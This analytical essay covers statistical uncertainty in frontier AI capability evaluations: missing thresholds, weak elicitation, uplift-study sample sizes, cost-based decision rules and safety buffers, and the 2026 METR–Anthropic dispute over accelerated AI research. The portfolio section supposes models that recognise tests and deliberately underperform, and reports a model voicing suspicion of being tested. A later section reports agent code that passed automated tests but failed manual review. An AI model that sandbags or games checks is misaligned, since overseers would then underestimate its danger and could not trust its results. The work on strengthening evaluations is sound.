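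OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model nearly saturated one of four tests of biology knowledge and troubleshooting and matched or beat experts on the other three, but OpenAI had not explained how these results put o3 below that threshold. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges without internet access, but the company had not said what percentage would count as dangerous.

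For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported results on six multiple-choice tests related to weapons and mentioned open-ended expert testing, but gave no human scores for comparison. The critic conceded that the model's cyber results were low enough to suggest safety, though the company had not published a cut-off for the cyber tests either. Anthropic published cut-offs for many of its tests but seldom explained them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that one biology test was too saturated to rule anything out. For Claude 4, it reported that its models scored below the cut-off on the same test, without mentioning the earlier judgement.

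An interval of 65% to 75% around Deep Research's score would not have shown its margin, because the threshold was not expressed as a score. A stated cut-off would have been more useful than an interval, because readers can roughly calculate an interval from the score and the number of tasks.

The critic also argued that weak elicitation made the scores too low. Meta reported a 5% success rate on a set of cyber tests, which other researchers raised to 100%. On its only test of AI research, Google DeepMind gave the model one attempt and got a score of about 0.15, which rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Anthropic reported 0.21 on part of a set of research-engineering tasks for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, although Anthropic warned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Errors of this size are much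 larger than most of the sampling intervals in the table above.

In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as picking the best of several attempts, but it believed that the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. It had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of 10 tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. A model with that success rate passes 65% of such tasks under the ten-try rule and 10% under a single-try rule, if its attempts are independent. The 2025 reports used a single try for AI research tasks. Readers need to know which rule a company used to interpret a score, even if the score is reported with an interval.

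The examples are strong evidence that a published claim of safety could rest on a score with no stated connection to the threshold. They were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how common it is. The critic did not claim that the models were dangerous, and doubted that test results had much effect on companies' decisions.

### Judging a model on several kinds of evidence

Developers can answer that they don't use a single score to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the interval around one score shouldn't decide it either. Anthropic used a portfolio of evaluations to reach its verdict on novel weapons for Claude Opus 5.5. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. The August risk report likewise divides its argument about misaligned AI into eight claims, which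 cover models' ability to act covertly, their known faults and the safeguards around them.

This argument is sound when the evidence is varied. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing one test unnoticed and a 20% chance of passing a second, independent test, it has only a 4% chance of passing both. But these probabilities can't simply be multiplied if the tests share a weakness. If the same poor scaffold holds the model back in both, or the model recognises both as tests and underperforms, the chance can stay close to 20%. Test recognition is a practical concern, since Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. A portfolio therefore needs an estimate of how its errors are related, just as an interval for a task suite needs to account for task families.

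The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways of building the argument, and sampling error matters differently in each.

A relative assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. When the new model is far from the threshold, even a large measurement error would not bring it close, so the report accepts modest gains without deeper testing. But small gains can add up unnoticed if each release is compared only with the previous one. Suppose each release scores 3 points higher than the last, and the interval for each comparison is ±5 points. No release differs detectably from its predecessor, yet the fifth new release scores 15 points above the model originally judged safe. Comparing every release with that original model would reveal the change.

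A bottleneck assessment tests for skills that an attacker could not do without, so the developer needs to show only that the model lacks one of them. However, each additional test is another chance to conclude wrongly that the model lacks a skill. Across five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one such error can reach 23%. Simes's correction is enough to control this error, although it is too weak to support a claim that all five capabilities are below their thresholds. The argument also depends on experts having identified a real bottleneck, which a confidence interval cannot establish.

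In a threat simulation, people carry out a safe version of a large part of an attack, with and without the model. It is the most realistic of the three and needs the most participants. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a negative result may reflect the experiment's design, and that a larger sample might reveal an effect hidden by noise.

The developers' argument justifies using judgement to combine results, but developers still need to report how uncertain each result is. Experts who see only two percentages cannot know to give less weight to the one based on 4 tasks than to the one based on 1,829.

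### The samples that uplift studies need

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of uplift, the increase in people's ability to cause harm when a model helps them. They concluded that existing studies, including evaluations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had inadequate sample sizes, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered.

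The measure that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend is a ratio:

U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it)

A U of 1 means that the model made no difference. Suppose 2 of 20 novices complete a task with ordinary tools and 6 of 20 complete it with a model's help. Then U is 3, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.7 to 13. The interval includes 1, so a company could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift. It also includes 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern.

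Their remedy is an equivalence test, which requires the evaluator to show that the effect lies within limits set in advance. For a safety claim the upper limit matters, so U would have to be shown to be below 5. The example with 40 novices does not meet this requirement, because its one-sided upper bound on U is about 10. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern. An equivalence test with the same power would need about 470 people in each group if the true success rates were 10% and 30%.

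If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio U has a denominator of zero and is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have before. However, a control group of 20 with a true success rate of 5% would have no successes 36% of the time by chance. The resulting false alarm would err on the side of caution.

Vaccaro and colleagues want corrections for testing several capabilities at once to be lenient, because a strict correction can hide a real risk. This seems to contradict Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who correct for the number of tests, but the two kinds of test have different null hypotheses. In an uplift study, the null hypothesis is usually that the model makes no difference, so a stricter correction makes harm harder to detect, whereas in a rule-out test it is that the capability is present, so a stricter correction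 makes safety harder to claim. A company that adopts a correction without saying which kind of test it used could make its evidence look more cautious when the correction has made it less cautious.

### What outside standards and laws require

The Frontier Model Forum treats intervals as optional, saying that assessment results "may include error margins or confidence intervals" because small differences in performance could affect judgements about capability. It recommends rigorous analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty, safety margins where experts must compensate for missing evidence, and extra room for better elicitation techniques after release. It also says that some developers register their analysis plans in advance, which would prevent them from choosing a cut-off after seeing the score. The Forum considers this undesirable in some cases because evaluators often discover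 flaws in a test only while running it.

None of this binds its members. The report describes current practice and leaves open how a developer should decide when a capability has become concerning, so a company could follow it and still publish a score without a cut-off or an uncertainty interval.

Vaccaro and colleagues go further, recommending that studies report full effect sizes with confidence intervals and that national AI safety institutes review the methods before data collection begins. These recommendations have no legal force either.

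Governments have made parts of the frameworks compulsory. According to GovAI, company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework, and the RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act, also asks developers to include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including from capability gains after a test and weak elicitation.

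Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. It promises to publish capability evaluations and their results in each risk report, which is specific enough for an outsider to check. However, the required contents do not include sample sizes, uncertainty intervals or the result that would have changed the verdict.

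## Deciding when the interval may include the threshold

A developer that publishes an interval still needs a rule for what to do when the interval includes the threshold. The developer could miss a crossing by carrying on as before with a model that has reached the threshold, or raise a false alarm by strengthening safeguards or halting when the model has not reached it. A more cautious rule leads to fewer missed crossings but more false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both.

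### Three rules for one estimate

Let m be the estimated margin in doublings and s its standard error, and suppose the errors in m are normally distributed.

The simplest rule is to act when m is zero or less. This rule ignores s, so a developer with 5 tasks and one with 500 would treat the same estimate the same way. If a model is exactly at the threshold, the developer will take no action half the time. The rule places the burden of proof on neither side and resembles the balance of probabilities in a civil court.

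A developer can instead act when the one-sided 95% bound reaches the threshold, which happens when m is less than 1.645s. The developer then has to show that the model is below the threshold, and a noisy test makes that harder. If the developer acts only when the data prove that the model has crossed the threshold, the burden of proof falls on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, and a noisy test makes the developer less likely to have to act.

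The third rule is to choose the action with the lower expected cost. If q is the probability that the model has crossed, C_M the cost of a missed crossing and C_F the cost of a false alarm, the developer should act when

q > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer acts once q exceeds 5%. If every margin was equally plausible before the test, q exceeds 5% exactly when m is less than 1.645s, so this is the same rule as the one-sided 95% bound. Acting on the point estimate amounts to treating the two mistakes as equally bad. A developer that uses either of these simpler rules has therefore chosen how much weight to give each mistake, perhaps without noticing. The burden of proof shifts toward the developer as missed crossings become worse relative to false alarms.

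The table gives the chance that a developer acts under four cost ratios, for a 40-hour threshold and a standard error of 0.6 doublings.

| True horizon | Equal costs (point estimate) | 4 to 1 | 19 to 1 (one-sided 95% bound) | 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% | 16% |
| 20 hours | 5% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 80 hours | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

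Sequential tests can reach a decision with fewer runs, but somebody still has to choose a column.

The expected-cost rule can also use evidence from outside the test, which makes it both more efficient and easier to abuse. Suppose the estimated margin is 0.8 doublings. On the test alone, q is 9%, and a developer with a 19-to-1 ratio acts. If the trend in earlier models gives a forecast of 2 doublings, with a standard error of 1, combining it with the test result lowers q to about 1.5%, and the developer does not act. The developer usually makes this forecast, and it bears the losses from false alarms, while much of the harm from a missed crossing falls on other people. It would be better for an outside body to set the ratio and the forecast, and it should do so before the test.

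Reviewers can put the burden of proof on the developer without using a formula. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR did not have to prove the conclusion false to make this finding. Its objections included the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey.

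### A buffer for a 40-hour threshold

These rules apply to one model on one day. A developer that keeps training also has to allow for progress before the next test. With g months between tests and a doubling time of D months, the safety buffer is

B = 1.645s + g/D

If the standard error is 0.6 doublings, about what the upper limits of METR's intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 imply, the developer needs a margin of 0.99 doublings for measurement error. Six months of growth at 3.6 months per doubling adds another 1.67 doublings. The total is about 2.65 doublings, so the developer should act when the measured horizon reaches 40/2^2.65, or about 6.4 hours.

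That is early, because at the same pace a model with a true horizon of 6.4 hours is still more than nine months of progress away from 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, at 5.3 hours, would have fallen just short of the trigger, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, well past it.

| Change to the calculation | Buffer, in doublings | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 6.4 hours |
| Standard error halved to 0.3 | 2.16 | 9.0 hours |
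| Tests every three months | 1.82 | 11.3 hours |
| Both of these | 1.33 | 15.9 hours |
| Threshold uncertain too, with a standard error of 0.5 | 2.95 | 5.2 hours |
| Extra 0.6 doublings for weak elicitation | 3.25 | 4.2 hours |

Halving the standard error raises the trigger by half a doubling, or 1.8 months of progress. Halving the time between tests raises it by 0.83 doublings, or three months, and needs no new tasks. Even a perfect test, repeated every six months, would need a trigger of 12.6 hours. The 0.6 doublings in the last row is how far GPT-4o's horizon fell when METR changed its testing software. Allowing for a change of that size roughly cancels the gain from halving the standard error.

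Adding the two terms in full is conservative because it limits the risk on the last day before the next test. Suppose a model's measured horizon is exactly 6.4 hours and the developer continues development. If every horizon was equally plausible before the test, the chance that the developer's newest model has passed 40 hours is about 0.1% after three months and reaches 5% only at the end of the sixth. The average chance over the six months is below 1%. A developer that trains nothing new in that time has less growth to allow for.

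Growth is an expected change in one direction, so it has to be added to the buffer in full. Only the uncertainty about the growth rate combines with the measurement error as an independent error, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Here that uncertainty adds just 0.04 doublings to the buffer. Treating the growth itself as an independent error would understate the buffer at 1.94 doublings and give a trigger of 10.4 hours.

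### How METR and Anthropic read a speed-up of 1.9

In autumn 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether it had reached a threshold that fell within its interval. Its policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. The words "or expect" partly serve as a buffer, because they allow an expected doubling to count before it is observed.

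The policy also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress would take a four- to ninefold speed-up of researchers' labour at first, and perhaps tenfold by now, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, but the agreement means little because METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

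METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, comes from a trend line through the index scores of successive Anthropic models. Adding unreleased models had already moved the estimate, which was 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and suspects they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add about as little information as two tasks from one family.

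The shape of the line matters more. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Rodriguez, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that almost every version still gave a figure near two. She considers the strongest objection to be the philosopher Toby Ord's, that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. dprkay allowed for both a jump and a change of slope and got 1.63. This is reasonable to try, and Epoch AI had included a trend with both in its own tests for acceleration.

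The next table applies the expected-cost rule to these readings. It assumes that each reading has the standard error implied by METR's interval, which is probably too small for the more complicated readings.

| Reading | Speed-up | Chance that it is 2 or more | Act if a missed crossing costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private numbers, as METR ran them | 1.97 | 46% | 1.2 false alarms |
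| Steeper line from October 2025 | 1.9 | 37% | 1.7 |
| Jump with Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.63 | 10% | 9 |
| Larger jump, or other companies' models included | 1.4 | 1% | 80 |

Anthropic would have acted in none of the four rows using the point estimate, and in the first three using the one-sided bound. Someone who gave the last three rows equal weight would put the chance of a crossing at 16% and act if a missed crossing were more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

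A false alarm would have done fairly little harm here. The company's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, and systematic checks of Claude's behaviour. It would want most of that within a year anyway if progress continued at the same pace, and none of it requires a halt. Treating a missed crossing as five times as bad as a false alarm seems easy to defend, so the case for acting was good even for a reader who took Ord's objection seriously.

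Anthropic and METR assessed the threshold without framing the question in terms of an interval. In August, Anthropic placed itself below the threshold, but with less confidence than before because its task-based tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR also thought that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

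Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from its results that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the previous two years, which is almost word for word the policy's definition of a doubled rate. The same article mentions disagreements within METR's team. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research and promised the company's own analysis.

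Some of the disagreement is about the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but according to Infobae, METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the right baseline were 10% faster, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.7. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. METR also saw evidence that made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't give that evidence much weight because Anthropic redacted it and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

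Anthropic determined on 10 November that it had met the threshold. If the July models had already crossed it, as METR thinks they may have, the delay was up to 118 days, or nearly four months. At double the old pace, that delay allows as much progress as almost eight months did before. A buffer has to cover this kind of delay as well as the gap between tests, because people need time to collect the evidence and agree on what it means.

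### What a narrower interval costs

Adding tasks near the crossing is the most dependable way to reduce s. A developer using the buffer above has to make its decision at around 6.4 hours, so tasks of about that length are the useful ones, and they take far less time to measure than 40-hour tasks. If a suite has 40 independent tasks in that range, halving the standard error would take about 120 more. With four people attempting each new task, the timing alone would take roughly 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work, to gain 1.8 months of progress before the trigger. Testing twice as often gains more with less work. However, repeated tests on one suite share its errors, so a suite that understates a model's horizon in January will probably do so again in April.

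Using a shared slope requires no new tasks. In the earlier worked example, where the horizon was 5.7 hours and the standard error 1.18 doublings, treating the slope as known reduces the standard error to 0.83. The noise term in the buffer falls from 1.9 doublings to 1.4, and the trigger rises from 3.3 hours to 4.9. A shared slope also predicts left-out results better, but it can make a model look safer than it is if the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, it shortened the estimated horizon by half a doubling, nearly as much as the trigger rises in the example. A developer should use a shared slope for a rule-out claim only if the claim also holds with the model's own slope.

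Some statistical models pool data across AIs. In an item-response model like Nguyen and Fithian's, the results of 26 AI models help estimate how hard each task is. If most earlier models of similar strength failed an eight-hour task, a new model's failure on it is less surprising and should lower its estimated ability less. This reduces the noise from an unlucky mix of tasks, provided that the new model finds the same tasks hard. It may not, as when Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on four research-engineering tasks that its predecessor had mostly failed. Pooling also adds little for the longest tasks, because no earlier model succeeded on them often enough to separate hard tasks from very hard ones.

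An evaluator can also pool over time by combining the measurement with a forecast from the trend. If the standard error is 0.6 for the measurement and 1 for the forecast, the combined standard error is 0.51. However, pooling underestimates a model that leaps ahead of the trend. If the model measures two doublings above the forecast, the combined estimate is only about 1.5 above, so the developer would lose half a doubling of warning when it most needed it. The pooled estimate is better for tracking the industry, but the measurement alone is safer for a trigger.

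### When other errors are larger than sampling noise

There is good evidence that weak elicitation and unrepresentative tasks cause much larger errors than statistical noise does, so a critic could say that this precision is beside the point. METR (2025) ran an agent on a few real software tasks and found that the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. Naam compared benchmark horizons with companies' internal figures, and they differed by around five doublings. In the Anthropic case, the choice between a jump and a steeper slope changed the answer more than the noise did.

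The arithmetic partly supports the critic. Suppose these other errors have a standard error of one doubling and are independent of the sampling error. Combined with a sampling error of 0.6 doublings, the total is 1.17. Halving the sampling error then reduces the noise term in the buffer by only 0.2 doublings, or about three weeks of progress. If sampling were the only source of error, the reduction would be 1.8 months. A developer in that position should spend its next month on better scaffolds or more realistic tasks before paying people to time another hundred tasks.

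It would still need a buffer, and a larger one, because the noise term rises from 0.99 doublings to 1.9, which lowers the trigger from 6.4 hours to 3.3. If the developer believes its tests overstate dangerous ability, as METR's manual reviews suggest for ordinary software work, it could argue for a smaller buffer. But it would have to show that the same gap exists for the dangerous activity. The gap may be smaller there, because an attacker who needs a program to work once has little need for code that passes review.

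Outsiders can also check the estimate of sampling noise. Two evaluators with the same table of results will calculate similar intervals, but they may never agree on how much ability a better scaffold would have elicited. The sampling term is therefore a sensible minimum for the buffer, to which the developer adds an explicit allowance for other sources of uncertainty.

### Early triggers and the risk of ignoring them

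Another objection to setting the trigger at 6.4 hours for a danger at 40 is that if it goes off most of a year early, staff may learn to disregard it and the company may rewrite the rule. Anthropic's history gives this some support. AiNews reports that the company dropped its automatic pause after its models had entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. According to Rodriguez, when Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met in November, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

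But none of this happened because a buffer was too wide. Semafor quotes an executive who worried about competitors "blazing ahead", and that worry would make a company just as reluctant to stop at a trigger of 39 hours. The burden of the response probably matters more than how early the trigger comes, and an early trigger can have a less burdensome response.

For example, a developer could start testing every three months when a model measures 6.4 hours, and begin preparing stronger safeguards. Testing more often reduces the buffer to 1.82 doublings, so the full safeguards need not take effect until a model measures 11.3 hours, about three months later at the usual pace. If the developer also halved the standard error in those months, the full safeguards could wait until 15.9 hours. Anthropic's policy takes a similar approach to AI systems that might commit sabotage. While the risk is merely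 plausible, Anthropic accepts a fairly simple argument based on the models' limitations, and it expects more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

The two steps work only if models approach the threshold gradually. Anthropic's measured horizon rose from 5.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months later, passing both 6.4 and 11.3 hours in a single release. Part of that increase may have been noise, but a developer could not have known this at the time. The first trigger would have been useful only if the developer had tested versions of the new model during training.
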